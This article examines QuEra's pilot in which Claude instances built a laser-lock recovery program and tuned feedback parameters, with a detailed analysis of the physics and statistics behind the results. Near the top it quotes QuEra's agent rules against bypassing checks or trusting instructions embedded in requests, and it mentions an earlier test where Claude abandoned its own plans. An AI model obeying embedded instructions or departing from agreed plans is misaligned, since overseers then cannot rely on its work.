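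QuEra published rules for AI agents that write code for its quantum computers in July 2026, six weeks before it announced the laser results. A bug in this code can change how an experiment behaves on real atoms and may go unnoticed until the results come back wrong. QuEra keeps the rules in files next to the code. A general file lists the sensitive code, its owners, the changes that need human approval, and the tests an agent must run. Folders closer to the hardware have stricter rules, which an agent sees automatically when it works there.

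An agent that proposes a change must report which commands it ran, what passed, what failed and what it didn't check. It must also show which lines it wrote and which a person wrote. It may not directly change the protected versions of the code, skip the automatic checks, or trust instructions just because they came with a request, for example on a web page or in a pasted prompt.

Rules in a file work only if the agent follows them, and Claude may not, since it abandoned plans in the diode test. Software can enforce some of the other rules, because a protected version of the code can reject an unapproved change whatever the agent intended. QuEra does not connect these rules to the laser pilot, but the recovery program would presumably have to meet them before it could run on a live computer.

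## How Claude developed the recovery program

QuEra had tried to automate the harder recoveries with a hand-written script before it gave the problem to Claude. According to *Holding the Light* (2026), QuEra's technical post on the pilot, the script needed a laser-systems engineer who understood how and why the lock fails, a software engineer who knew how to command the instruments, an algorithms designer who worked out the recovery logic, and a tester who tried it against the many ways a lock can break.

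The script followed the same steps a person takes at the bench. It relocked the laser 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt, according to noze's summary of the case study.

Using the script would have shortened the average interruption only a little. If an expert had taken over whenever it failed and needed the usual 5 to 10 minutes, the average recovery would have lasted 150 seconds plus 42% of the expert's time, or between 4.6 and 6.7 minutes. An expert would also have had to stay on call for the roughly four in ten faults that the script didn't fix. Running the script a second time might have fixed some of these faults, but not those it had no steps for.

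QuEra says in both its press release and its technical post that the four specialists worked for two to three weeks, while noze reports several months. Both could be true if the longer figure includes trials on the laser after the first version was ready, but the shorter one is better supported because it comes from QuEra itself. QuEra also says the pilot took weeks to bring up, so Claude was clearly quicker than the specialists only if they needed months.

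### The development loop

For the new attempt, QuEra let Claude run its own experiments on the testbed. noze describes a repeating cycle of four roles, each filled by a fresh instance of Claude. A fresh instance is a separate run of the model that has no memory of earlier runs and only its instructions and files to work from.

1. The first instance proposes a change that might make recovery faster or more reliable.
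2. The second writes the change into the script.
3. The third runs the script on the live laser and logs every step.
4. The fourth reads the log and decides what to change next.

In an invented example of one pass, the last log shows that the script spent 40 seconds turning the birefringent filter after a light knock, although the wavelength had hardly changed. The first instance proposes skipping the filter in such cases, and the second adds that condition to the script. The third runs the new version after several more knocks. Most recoveries now take ten seconds, but in one the piezo reached the end of its range before it found the resonance. The fourth instance keeps the new condition and proposes starting each piezo search from the middle of its range.

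noze does not explain why QuEra used fresh instances. One likely benefit is that an instance that did not propose a change has less reason to read an ambiguous log in its favour. A fresh instance also avoids working through a long history of abandoned ideas. The disadvantage is that it loses anything its predecessors did not write down, so the script and the logs had to serve as the loop's memory.

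Anthropic's *Long running Claude* gives similar advice on scientific coding without constant supervision. An agent should save each meaningful piece of work in Git, which keeps earlier versions of files, so that people can go back if something goes wrong. It also needs a way to know whether it is making progress, such as a number to improve or a set of tests to pass. In QuEra's loop, Claude could judge its progress by whether each run restored the laser's lock and how long that took.

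The cycle ran for hundreds of passes overnight, with nobody attending it. By morning, according to noze, the script needed about six seconds and had succeeded 96% of the time on the development run. It was therefore about 25 times faster than the hand-written script, and failures had fallen from 42 in 100 attempts to 4. (The finished program did slightly better still, at 99.3%, in a later 700-trial test without Claude.)

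noze's account can sound as if one night's work replaced months of engineering. But the night was part of a pilot that lasted weeks, and some of that time probably went into writing drivers, setting safety limits and finding a way to disturb the laser automatically.

At 300 passes in 12 hours, a pass lasts 2 minutes 24 seconds on average, less than one attempt with the old script. Even after recovery became faster, most passes could have included only a few trials, too few to estimate a success rate accurately. A script that works 90% of the time has a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row, compared with 82% for a script that works 96% of the time. The detailed log was probably more useful than the score, because it could show which control had moved, how the laser had responded and how long each step had taken.

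QuEra says Claude used the loop to work through hundreds of cases, including every neighbouring mode the laser can fall into, wrong-mode locks, and stale calibrations, where a stored setting no longer gives the wavelength it used to. For example, ten neighbouring modes and three stored settings, each either correct or stale, would give 80 possible starting points. Testing each one five times at 150 seconds per attempt would take nearly 17 hours at the bench. QuEra describes Claude's advantage as one of scale. Claude used the same instruments as the engineers, and a person could in principle have done the same work.

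QuEra writes that it gave the problem to "a single AI agent", which seems to conflict with noze's four instances. QuEra is probably counting the instances as one agent because all four were Claude and formed one system with one task. But the phrase makes the contrast with QuEra's four specialists look greater than it was, since the work still had to be divided into roles.

Neither company says which Claude model developed the program. In the press release, QuEra's president, Takuya Kitagawa, refers only to Anthropic's "frontier AI models". Other laboratories therefore cannot tell whether the model they use would do as well. The result is also hard to compare with the laser-diode test, in which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote careful plans and then did not follow them. Claude may have done better at QuEra because the model was newer, or because the loop and the drivers made such mistakes less likely.

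### From a fixed sequence to a decision tree

noze attributes the improvement to a change in the script's structure. Claude replaced the fixed sequence with a decision tree, a series of conditions in which each result determines the next step. The new program reads the instruments before it moves anything. If the frequency has barely changed, most of the controls have nothing to correct, so the program adjusts one or two and leaves the rest alone.

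QuEra has not published either program. The pseudocode below is a reconstruction based on these descriptions and on how titanium-sapphire lasers generally work. The real programs must be much longer.

The hand-written script, reconstructed:

```
turn the birefringent filter to its stored position
tilt the etalon to its stored position
sweep the piezo until the cavity signal appears
switch the feedback on
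```

Claude's recovery program, reconstructed:

```
read the cavity signal and the wavelength

if the wavelength is close to the target:
    sweep the piezo
else if the etalon can correct the difference:
    adjust the etalon, then sweep the piezo
else:
    sweep the birefringent filter
    adjust the etalon, then sweep the piezo

switch the feedback on
check the cavity signal and the wavelength
```

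Leaving a control alone saves time and can prevent a new fault. A fixed sequence turns the birefringent filter even after a light knock, and if the filter's stored position is out of date, this could make an easy fault harder to fix. This could explain some of the old script's failures, although noze gives no breakdown of them.

Besides skipping unnecessary steps, the finished program probably shortened the remaining steps or the pauses between them. Skipping steps cannot explain all of the gain in speed, because the hardest faults still need the coarse controls, yet the program repairs them in 10 to 14 seconds, more than ten times faster than a typical attempt with the old script. A script that copies a person may also copy the person's pauses, such as waiting several seconds for a reading to settle, while a program can check the reading continuously and move on as soon as it is steady.

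Engineers had used this kind of branching before, for example in the software for the strontium clock lasers. Claude's contribution was to find conditions and movements that worked for QuEra's more complicated laser.

QuEra criticized its old script for handling only the failures its programmers had thought to list, a limit it says applies to any fixed script. Claude's program is also fixed and does not learn while it runs. Its advantage is that its conditions depend on instrument readings, so it can repair a fault without identifying the cause. For example, a slammed door and a dropped tool can leave the laser in the same state, which the same branch will repair. The program could still fail if the laser reached a state that never came up during development.

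It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from Claude and how much from running so many experiments. QuEra calls the testbed the pilot's "single biggest enabler". A fairer comparison would have given the four specialists the same automated tests and asked them to rewrite their script as a decision tree, but QuEra does not report one. Ordinary optimisation software could also have run all night, but it would normally have adjusted only the numbers already in the script, such as the speed of a sweep. Claude could change the order of the steps and add new conditions.

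### Where Claude needed people

Someone who knew the laser still had to check Claude's ideas. Evgeny Ostroumov, who led the laser side of the project, stopped Claude more than once from pursuing ideas that QuEra says "looked right and were not".

QuEra gives no examples, but the tests could easily produce such an idea. Suppose the test equipment always pushed the laser's frequency upwards. A program that searched downwards first would recover faster, and every log would support the change. A laser specialist would know that real disturbances push the frequency both ways, and would reject the idea or change the test.

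Ostroumov caught these ideas before Claude had spent much effort on them, so he must have reviewed at least some of its plans between runs. During an unattended night, a wrong idea could use up many passes before an engineer saw it.

A more basic limitation, according to noze, was that Claude could not diagnose faults in the equipment itself. If Claude tells the etalon to tilt and the wavelength stays the same, the motor may have slipped, or the wavelength instrument may have frozen and be repeating an old value. An engineer can look at the motor or try another instrument, but Claude has only the readings, which could be identical in both cases.

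In an automated loop, a hardware fault can also lead to bad changes in the program. If a mirror slowly moves out of alignment overnight, recovery gets worse whatever the script does. The instance reading the log might blame the latest change and ask for another, and the script could accumulate conditions that only compensate for the misalignment. A fresh instance would not necessarily notice, because it would depend on the same readings.

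Better sensors can make some physical problems visible to an agent. noze describes a case at Tetsuwan Scientific, a laboratory-automation company that also tested MHS. A camera detected bubbles in a tube held by a robotic arm. The system searched the laboratory for other connected devices and messaged the staff to propose spinning the tube gently in a centrifuge. A camera on QuEra's testbed could show that a beam had moved, but engineers would have to anticipate which parts might fail and install a suitable sensor for each.

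## How the recovery program finds and repairs a fault

The recovery program starts with no information about what went wrong. According to QuEra's technical post, the program reads the live instruments, classifies the disturbance from the readings, runs the matching recovery and verifies the result. It reports success only if the signal from the reference cavity shows a lock and the absolute wavelength matches the target.

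### Why the program sits above the fast feedback loop

A feedback loop holds the laser steady by correcting it every few microseconds (millionths of a second). The recovery program is separate and acts only when the loop has failed.

Delay is the main reason for this division. By the time a late correction arrives, the error may have reversed, and the correction then makes it worse. If the laser's frequency swings up and down f times a second and each correction arrives τ seconds late, the correction lags behind the swing by

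360° × f × τ

A correction that lags the error by 180° adds to it. A delay of one microsecond causes this lag when the error swings 500,000 times per second. An ordinary program that reads an instrument through a driver and sends back a command might need 10 milliseconds, which causes the same lag at only 50 swings per second. Vibration from footsteps and machinery reaches that rate, so the program would amplify some of the disturbances it was meant to remove.

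Engineers therefore build fast feedback loops in dedicated electronics. Seo, Park and colleagues (2026) improved one with a field-programmable gate array, a chip with circuits that can be configured for a single task. The chip estimates the disturbance acting on the laser and helps an ordinary feedback controller cancel it.

The fast loop could not do the program's job, because a controller cannot tell from the loop's error signal alone whether the laser is perfectly tuned or far off. The student project *Pound-Drever-Hall Laser Stabilization for Quantum Optical Control* explains that the error signal in this type of lock is roughly the slope of a curve of the light reflected from the cavity against the laser's frequency. That slope is zero at a resonance and close to zero far from any resonance.

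### Reading the instruments and classifying the fault

Live readings matter because stored settings go out of date quickly. *A simple digital system for tuning and long-term frequency stabilisation* (2014) describes a system that held a titanium-sapphire laser at one frequency for about 20 minutes. Over that time, the system had to raise a control voltage from zero to about 0.7 volts, partly to compensate for changes in temperature and air pressure. A script that restored the voltage from 20 minutes earlier would have moved the laser off its target frequency.

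The cavity signal and the wavelength are enough to tell the main cases apart. The table is a reconstruction of how a program could use them.

| Cavity signal | Wavelength | Likely state | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | On target | Correct lock | None |
| Locked | Off target | Wrong-mode lock | Release the lock, then use the coarser controls |
| Not locked | On target | Blocked beam or small shift | Sweep the piezo and restart the feedback |
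| Not locked | Off target | Mode hop | Use the etalon or the birefringent filter, depending on the distance |
| No light | No reading | Laser off, or beam blocked close to it | Move nothing and report a failure |

A program that monitored only the cavity signal would do nothing about a wrong-mode lock, and it could also react when nothing was wrong. For example, the laser in *A Field-Deployable 2U Ultra-Stable Laser with Sub-Hertz Linewidth* starts relocking whenever the light passing through its cavity falls below a set brightness. Vibration can make the brightness jump and trigger an unnecessary relock.

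On a quantum computer, such a false alarm could ruin a computation that would have survived the flicker. If the wavelength is still on target, a program can wait a fraction of a second and read the cavity signal again before it adjusts anything.

### Illustration: a briefly blocked beam

This case and the next are illustrations built from QuEra's description. The numbers are invented, and the target wavelength in both is 800.0000 nm.

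Suppose an engineer blocks the beam to the reference cavity for a fifth of a second. The laser keeps running, and the wavelength instrument, which receives its light by another path, still shows 800.0000 nm. But the detector at the cavity receives no light, so the feedback loses its error signal. Before the light returns, the controller moves the piezo slightly. This shifts the laser off the cavity's narrow resonance, but not by enough to change the last digit of the displayed wavelength.

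The laser is not locked but its wavelength is on target, so the program follows the branch for a small disturbance. It leaves the birefringent filter and the etalon alone, consistent with noze's report that the program adjusts only one or two controls when the frequency has barely moved. It switches the feedback off, which clears the accumulated error, and sweeps the piezo over a narrow range around its last good position. When light passes through the cavity again, the program switches the feedback back on. It then reads both instruments and reports success, because the cavity signal shows a lock and the wavelength is 800.0000 nm.

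Physicists had already automated this kind of recovery on a simpler laser. In *An auto-locking ultra-stable laser with sub-hertz linewidth* (2022), they repeatedly switched off the laser's light, and the controller relocked the laser 157 times.

If something still blocks the beam, the sweep finds no resonance. The program should then stop and report a failure instead of moving the coarser controls. The simpler software in *A self-injection locked DBR laser for laser cooling of beryllium ions* moves a piezo until a detector picks up transmitted light. If a card blocked the detector, a routine like this could pass the right setting repeatedly and never stop.

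### Illustration: a large hop

Suppose someone drops a heavy tool on the table. The laser hops by 225 GHz, one jump of the birefringent filter in the commercial laser described earlier, and settles at 800.4800 nm. The feedback then locks it to a resonance of the reference cavity near that wavelength. The cavity is bright and the error signal is close to zero, so the fault can be detected only from the wavelength.

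A difference of 0.48 nm is too large for the etalon or the piezo to correct. The program therefore follows the branch for a large hop:

1. It switches the feedback off, so that the piezo no longer holds the laser at the wrong resonance.
2. It turns the birefringent filter and keeps reading the wavelength. At first almost nothing changes. Once the filter passes the threshold, the wavelength jumps to 800.0400 nm, and the program quickly eases the filter back before the laser can hop again.
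3. It tilts the etalon to remove most of the remaining 0.04 nm. The wavelength is now 800.0003 nm.
4. It sweeps the piezo until light passes through the cavity, and switches the feedback on.
5. It checks the cavity signal and the wavelength.

Suppose the cavity signal shows a lock but the wavelength is 800.0032 nm. If the cavity's mirrors are 10 centimetres apart, the laser has locked to the resonance next to the target resonance, 1.5 GHz away. The program has to reject this result, release the lock and move the piezo towards the target.

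In this example the wavelength shows which way to turn the filter. If the filter's calibration is stale, the program may also have to search on both sides of the expected setting. *A low maintenance Sr optical lattice clock* describes such a search for two diode lasers that work only within a certain range of current. When one of them unlocks, the software tries one current above the old value and one below it, each half the width of that range away. If a wavemeter shows that neither has worked, the software widens the steps and tries again.

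### What the two-part check can confirm

The wavelength reference only has to identify which resonance the laser is locked to, so it can be far less precise than the lock. The wavemeter in *A simple digital system for tuning and long-term frequency stabilisation* had a long-term absolute accuracy of 200 MHz, 200,000 times QuEra's illustrative tolerance of 1 kHz.

To identify the resonance reliably, the wavemeter's error must be less than half the spacing between neighbouring resonances. An accuracy of 200 MHz is enough for a cavity with mirrors 10 centimetres apart, where half the spacing is 750 MHz. If the mirrors are 50 centimetres apart, half the spacing is only 150 MHz, and the same wavemeter could indicate the wrong resonance. The reliability of QuEra's check therefore depends on the spacing of its cavity's resonances and the accuracy of its wavelength reference, neither of which the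 company has published.

The check also does not test whether the recovered light is as steady as it was before the fault. *An auto-locking ultra-stable laser with sub-hertz linewidth* describes a more demanding test. The team relocked its laser 100 times and, after each relock, measured the laser's spectrum ten times by comparing its light with that of a second stable laser. This takes too much equipment and time for a recovery program to do after every fault, but it would be useful as an occasional test of the recovered lock.

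### The 700-trial test

QuEra tested the finished program without Claude's involvement, running 100 timed trials for each of seven classes of disturbance. The program recovered the laser in 695 of the 700 trials (99.3%), usually within six seconds. It never reported a wrong-mode lock as a success. QuEra traced all five failures to one condition of the test equipment, not to the software.

Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* says the program recovers the lock without human intervention 99.3% of the time. That figure comes from faults that QuEra caused on purpose, not from everyday operation.

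A separate test was necessary because Claude had tried many versions of the program during development, and the version with the best score is often partly lucky. Suppose 20 versions each repair 90% of faults on average, and each is tested on 20 faults. There is a better than 90% chance that at least one version repairs all 20. Quoting its perfect score would exaggerate how good it is. QuEra avoided this problem by running new trials after the program was finished.

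### What the numbers support

If the 700 trials were independent, 695 successes would give a 95% confidence interval of about 98.3% to 99.7% for the program's true success rate on faults like these. If a computer had 20 lasers and each had one such fault a week, it would have 1,040 faults a year. An engineer would have to step in for about three of them at a 99.7% success rate and about 18 at 98.3%.

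The absence of false successes also has a statistical limit. If the program falsely reported success with probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing no false success in 700 independent trials would be

(1 − p)⁷⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.43%, so the test supports an upper bound of roughly 0.4%. But the calculation assumes that every trial could have produced a false success. A briefly blocked beam may never take the laser out of its mode, which leaves little opportunity for a wrong-mode lock. If only two of the seven classes carried a real risk of a wrong-mode lock, the relevant number of trials would be 200 and the upper bound would be 1.5%.

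This bound matters more to a customer than its size suggests, because if the program wrongly reports success, the computer could resume work with light of the wrong frequency. After an ordinary miss, the program reports that the laser is still out of lock, and someone can call an engineer.

The result also depends on how QuEra judged each trial. If the test used the same wavelength reference as the program, an error in that instrument could have let a lock on the wrong mode pass both checks. A second instrument would protect against this. On a live computer, the atoms could also reveal the mistake, because they would hardly respond to the light.

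The five misses had a common cause, which weakens the assumption that the trials were independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds for the next. A loose part or an overheated component, for example, could spoil several trials before anyone noticed, so the five misses might have come from one unlucky episode.

In that case the test recorded only one episode, which is too few to estimate reliably how often such episodes happen. By a standard calculation for rare events, one observed episode is compatible with a true average of about 0.03 to 5.6 episodes per 700 trials. If each episode caused five misses, the upper figure would mean 28 misses in 700 trials, and the interval for the success rate would run from about 96% to almost 100%.

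It is safer to count the misses against the program, because QuEra's press release does not describe the condition QuEra blames for them, and The Quantum Insider's report makes clear that the attribution is the company's own. Leaving the misses out gives 695 successes in 695 trials and a lower bound of about 99.6%. That would be fair if the condition could occur only on the test rig, for instance because the equipment that produced the disturbances had jammed. But if the cause was a sticking motor on the birefringent filter, a customer's computer could have the same problem.

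The 99.3% figure also gives each class of disturbance equal weight. If all five misses were in one class, the success rate for that class was 95%, with an interval of about 89% to 98%. A laser that mostly had faults of that class would then recover less than 99.3% of the time.

### How far the test resembled the development runs

noze reports that the test used the same randomised set of induced disturbances as the development run. Claude had spent hundreds of passes improving the program against those disturbances. The test therefore resembles an exam on problems that the student has already practised. It gives good evidence that the program can repair these faults repeatedly, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones.

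It is unclear whether the "same" set of disturbances means the same classes with new random strengths and timings, or an identical list. Even with an identical list, the trials would not be exact repeats, because the temperature and control positions would differ each time. But the list would still omit any type of fault that QuEra had not thought to include, which was also the weakness of the hand-written script.

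QuEra could measure this weakness by withholding some faults during development. For example, Claude might develop a program using five classes of disturbance, and engineers could then test it on the other two. A high score would show that the program's conditions also work for faults that weren't used to develop it.

Induced faults may also be simpler than accidental ones. Test equipment can disturb one part of the laser and then stop, but a person who bumps into the table may shake the mirrors and block the beam at the same time. Vibration from building work could continue throughout the recovery and make the laser hop again while the program is still correcting the previous hop.

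The test covered only one laser, and even two lasers of the same model would differ slightly in alignment and in the filter settings at which they hop. If the program contains thresholds that suit the testbed, engineers might have to measure them again for each new laser. A program that turns the filter until the wavelength changes should transfer more easily than one that always turns it by a fixed amount.

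### The 43 spontaneous mode hops

According to QuEra's technical post, the laser also hopped modes spontaneously 43 times over the weeks of the pilot, and the lock recovered every time. These hops partly answer the objection that the test used only induced faults, because they arose from ordinary conditions in a working laboratory and were the kind of fault most likely to end in a wrong-mode lock.

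Recovering from all 43 hops is consistent with the 99.3% success rate in the larger test, but the sample is too small to do much to confirm it. If the hops were independent, the result would support a lower bound of only about 93% on the success rate at 95% confidence. A program with a true success rate of 96% would recover from all 43 about 17% of the time.

It is also unclear what performed the recoveries. The technical post does not specify which version of the program was running, and QuEra's press release credits "the AI agent" with recovering from the real faults. If Claude directed some of the recoveries itself, they are not evidence that the program can work alone. If some happened during development, Claude may have used their logs to improve the program, which would make them partly practice. The record is perfect, so at least the versions that handled these hops must have worked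 well.

All 43 hops came from one laser in one laboratory, and they do not test the program on other accidental faults, such as blocked beams or electrical noise. To support a 99% success rate on spontaneous hops with the same confidence, the finished program would need about 300 recoveries without a failure, seven times as many as the pilot recorded.

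## How Claude tunes the lock to reduce noise

A locked laser still fluctuates around its target frequency. The size of the fluctuations depends partly on the twelve feedback parameters, which determine how strongly and how fast the control circuits correct the laser. Bad settings make the light noisier and the lock easier to lose. After the recovery program worked, QuEra asked Claude to find better settings.

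### Proportional, integral and derivative feedback

noze describes the twelve settings as PID parameters. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms that a common type of controller adds together:

correction = K_P × e + K_I × ∫ e dt + K_D × de/dt

e is the present frequency error, ∫ e dt is the error accumulated over time, and de/dt is the rate at which the error changes. An engineer or Claude chooses the multipliers K_P, K_I and K_D.

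The proportional term responds to the present error. It cannot completely remove a steady disturbance, because it makes no correction when the error is zero. If warming pushes the laser 100 kHz off target and the correction is nine times the remaining error, the laser settles 10 kHz off target, where the correction is 90 kHz.

The integral term removes that last 10 kHz. It keeps growing while any error remains and holds its value once the error is gone. But it reacts late, because when the error changes sign, the accumulated total still pushes the laser in the old direction for a while. A large K_I therefore makes the laser overshoot and swing back.

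The derivative term acts as a brake, weakening the correction when the laser is already moving quickly towards its target. But it also amplifies fast noise, because it responds to how quickly the error changes. It reacts a hundred times as strongly to an error that swings 200,000 times a second as to an equally large one that swings 2,000 times a second, even if the faster "error" is only electrical noise in the detector.

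### Where feedback reduces noise and where it adds to it

Engineers describe laser noise with a spectrum, which shows how much the frequency fluctuates at each speed, from slow drifts to swings lasting a few millionths of a second. Feedback changes the spectrum according to

S_closed = S_free / |1 + G|²

S_free is the noise without feedback, and S_closed is the noise with it. The loop gain G is the size of the correction relative to the error that caused it.

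If a disturbance alone would shift the laser by n, the error that remains is e = n − G × e, so e = n / (1 + G). The formula's denominator is squared because the spectrum measures squared fluctuations.

G depends on how fast the error fluctuates, and engineers write it as a complex number because it has a timing as well as a size. G is positive when the correction is in step with the error, but a correction that arrives half a cycle late makes G negative and adds to the error.

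The loop is fast enough to correct a fluctuation of 1,000 cycles per second, where G is 9 and |1 + G|² is therefore 100. If the noise without feedback was 500 Hz²/Hz (the usual unit for a frequency-noise spectrum), feedback cuts it to 5 Hz²/Hz and makes the swings ten times smaller.

At 200,000 cycles per second, the correction might arrive half a cycle late with 0.6 times the strength of the error, so G is −0.6. Then |1 − 0.6|² is 0.16, and dividing by it raises the same 500 Hz²/Hz of noise to 3,125 Hz²/Hz, so the laser would be quieter at that frequency with the feedback switched off.

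Feedback reduces noise at frequencies where |1 + G| is greater than 1 and adds noise where it is less than 1. Real loops usually do both, because every loop has some delay. Li, Huie and colleagues (2022), physicists at the University of Illinois, describe stabilisation loops as pushing noise to frequencies outside their bandwidth, the range of frequencies at which a loop can counter fluctuations. The displaced noise forms peaks in the spectrum called servo bumps ("servo" is another word for a feedback controller). Tuning moves these bumps and changes their height.

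### Why twelve parameters have no simple best setting

A laser with several actuators has several corrections acting at once, and G is their sum. This is what makes the parameters interdependent.

In an invented example, a slow piezo and a fast one both respond to a fluctuation of 2,000 cycles per second. The slow piezo responds half a cycle late and contributes −3 to G, while the fast one responds on time and contributes +3. These sum to zero, so the feedback does nothing at that frequency.

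To correct slow drifts better, an engineer now raises the slow piezo's gain by a third. Its contribution at 2,000 cycles per second becomes −4, so G becomes −1 and the formula divides by zero, because 1 + G is zero. In practice, the loop starts to oscillate and the lock drops. The engineer might conclude that the slow piezo was already at its limit. But if the fast piezo's contribution had risen to +6 at the same time, G would have been +2 and the noise would have fallen ninefold.

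Adjusting one parameter at a time can miss a much better combination, but there are too many combinations to try them all. Twelve parameters with ten possible values each give a trillion combinations, which would take more than 30,000 years to test at one per second. Even with only three values each, there would be 531,441.

Claude has to define "best" before choosing settings, because those with the least total noise may be close to the point of oscillation, where a small rise in the laser's power, which usually increases G, can break the lock. Slightly noisier settings might hold for days. Total noise can also be low even when there is a narrow peak at the frequency that disturbs the atoms most.

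### The tuning procedure

In the procedure QuEra describes, Claude changes a setting and recomputes the full noise spectrum from a new measurement. If the change makes the laser lose its lock, Claude reverts it. Claude uses early measurements to find which of the twelve parameters matter and later ones to search for better combinations. An overnight run then confirms the result.

The full spectrum shows Claude at which frequencies each change lowered the noise and at which it raised it, while a single total would show only the net change. If a higher K_I lowers the noise below 1,000 cycles per second but raises a bump at 200,000, Claude can keep the change and try to lower the bump with another parameter.

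Mapping the parameters first makes the search much smaller. If only four of the twelve had a strong effect, testing ten values of each would take 10,000 combinations instead of a trillion.

The overnight run is necessary because a short measurement almost never catches a rare failure. Before tuning, this lock dropped 1.6 times an hour, so the chance of a drop in any given ten seconds was less than 0.5%. A poor combination of settings could produce an excellent spectrum and still let the lock drop overnight.

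QuEra reports about 12,500 evaluations without a mode hop. Claude must have tried many bad settings, but the hardware interface's limits kept it from trying extreme ones. The worst result was a dropped lock, which Claude could undo by restoring the previous values. If the evaluations were independent, this implies a risk below about one hop in 4,000 evaluations. That is low enough for unattended work, especially since a recovery program can repair a hop.

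### Less noise and fewer lock drops

QuEra reports that residual frequency noise was five times lower after tuning. The press release does not specify whether this factor applies to the size of the fluctuations or to the squared quantity in a noise spectrum. If it applies to the squared quantity, the fluctuations became about 2.2 times smaller.

The lock had been dropping 1.6 times an hour, but with Claude's settings it did not drop at all in about 19 hours. The old rate would have produced about 30 drops in that time, so the difference is very unlikely to be luck. A quieter laboratory could explain part of it if the earlier rate was measured during working hours and the 19-hour run was mostly at night. Switching between the old and new settings every few hours would have ruled this out.

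Nineteen hours is too short to show that drops have become very rare. With 95% confidence, the new rate is below about 0.16 per hour, or about one drop every six hours. That is at least a tenfold improvement, but the laser might still lose its lock several times a day.

With the recovery program installed, 1.6 drops an hour would mean only about ten seconds of relocking, but each drop would damage the computation in progress. If drops occurred at random at the old rate of 1.6 an hour, a ten-hour computation would have about one chance in nine million of finishing without a drop. At 0.16 an hour, the chance would be about 21%. Libra's longest computations would need either a far lower rate than this run could demonstrate or a way to survive a brief loss of the laser.

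### A second wavelength in one night

QuEra then had Claude tune the lock at a second wavelength. Claude ran unattended and reduced the noise there to about a tenth of its earlier level in one night. QuEra says Claude worked out the settings from scratch, and that commissioning a new wavelength normally takes weeks of hands-on work.

The old settings may not work at a new wavelength, because G depends on the optics as well as the electronics. The laser's power and the reflectivity of the reference cavity's mirrors change with wavelength, and the slope of the error signal may change too. A K_P that was right at the first wavelength could be three times too high at the second.

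The procedure, measurements and safety practices from the first campaign carry over to the second wavelength, and QuEra credits these with reducing the work from weeks to one night. The shorter time is therefore not evidence that Claude had become better at tuning. Noise fell tenfold at the second wavelength and only fivefold at the first, but that doesn't show that Claude did a better job at the second. A wavelength that nobody has tuned carefully has more room for improvement, and a larger reduction can still leave more noise. For example, a fall from 100 units to 10 leaves more than a fall from 20 to 4.

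The second run is evidence that the method works when G changes, but both wavelengths belong to one laser set-up. A different laser would also have different piezos, with their own delays and resonances.

### Whether the published figures describe the same run

According to noze's case study, a specialist's tuning left an error of 15.7 millivolts (mV), which Claude reduced to 1.55 mV in 363 experiments over 16 unattended hours. This tenfold reduction is twice the factor in QuEra's announcement.

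*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, an essay on the elmerdata.ai blog, points out the discrepancy. The tenfold figure refers to the servo's root-mean-square error, a kind of average size of the error signal, and the fivefold figure refers to residual frequency noise. The essay notes that both may be right, since they may describe different quantities, but that Anthropic does not say so in its announcement.

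The tenfold and fivefold reductions must differ in the range of fluctuation speeds they include, their starting point, the instrument, or the run they describe. Different units alone cannot explain the gap, because the error voltage is proportional to the frequency error close to a resonance, so both should fall by the same factor. If the fivefold figure were for a squared quantity, it should have been hundredfold.

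The experiment counts are also ambiguous in this way. If all 12,500 evaluations took place within the 16 hours, each took 4.6 seconds on average and each experiment included about 34 of them, which is possible. But the first tuning campaign took weeks, so the 12,500 evaluations could equally cover the whole campaign, while the 363 experiments cover only its last night.

The 16-hour run was somewhat more likely to be on the first wavelength than the second, though the sources do not settle it. noze's account starts from a specialist's existing tune, while QuEra describes the second wavelength as tuned from scratch. noze also does not mention a second wavelength, and goes straight on to a test in which the specialist retuned "the same laser". However, the run's length and tenfold fall in noise do fit the second wavelength, which was tuned in "one unattended overnight run". Until QuEra publishes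 the data, the tenfold and fivefold figures are best treated as separate results, neither confirming the other.

### The comparison with a specialist

All tuning by error signal has a weakness, because the signal includes detector noise and the feedback moves the laser to cancel that noise as well as real errors.

The error signal can make the laser look more stable than it is. Suppose the laser fluctuates by 100 kHz without feedback and the detector adds noise equivalent to 5 kHz. With G at 9, the error signal shows fluctuations of about 10 kHz, close to the laser's actual 11 kHz. Raising G to 99 reduces the error signal tenfold, to 1 kHz, but the laser still fluctuates by about 5 kHz because it is now following the detector's noise.

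Engineers use the error signal anyway, because it is always available. The *Phase-Locked Loop Application Note* from Thorlabs, an optical equipment maker, describes measuring this signal to judge the quality of a lock and optimise the servo's parameters. Claude did the same, so its 1.55 mV result needed checking with an out-of-loop measurement, made with an instrument used in neither the feedback nor the tuning.

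QuEra's check was well designed. According to noze, the specialist retuned the laser from scratch by his own method without seeing Claude's result, and both sets of parameters were then tested with a phase noise analyser. This instrument measures how unsteady the light wave is across slow and fast fluctuations. Claude could not influence the analyser, so it could not have tuned the laser to suit the analyser.

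The two tunes were equal across most of the band but differed at a resonance near 220 kHz. The manual tune had left this noise peak in place, while Claude's settings suppressed it about a thousandfold. A linewidth-type measure, which expresses the spread of the laser's frequency as a single number, fell from 58 kHz with the manual tune to 21 kHz with Claude's.

QuEra says at the top of its press release that Claude held the laser "steadier than a specialist's manual tune". The overall spread was smaller with Claude's tune, and the advantage came from one peak. If the contributions add as squares, as they do for most measures of random noise, that peak accounted for about 87% of the squared total in the manual tune, and removing it explains nearly the whole difference.

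Claude may have achieved the thousandfold reduction at 220 kHz by weakening the feedback at that frequency or changing its timing. If G was about −0.97 there under the manual tune, 1 + G was 0.03 and the loop was multiplying the noise by about 1,100. Either change would bring |1 + G| back to about 1 and remove the peak. A total lag equal to a delay of 2.3 microseconds is enough to make a correction half a cycle late at 220 kHz. If this explanation is right, the specialist's settings had brought the loop close to oscillation, and Claude moved it away. A mechanical resonance in one of the actuators could also have contributed.

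An engineer who tunes the lock by hand while watching the total error can easily miss such a peak, because the total falls as the slow noise disappears, even while a narrow peak grows at a much higher frequency. Claude recomputed the whole spectrum after every change. A specialist looking at the same spectrum might well have found the peak too, so the advantage over hand tuning may come as much from the measurement as from Claude.

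Only one specialist took part. Another might have removed the resonance, or left more noise elsewhere. The specialist also spent less time on the task, since a manual session takes half an hour at most and Claude had at least a night. A fairer test would give several specialists the analyser's spectrum and a whole day.

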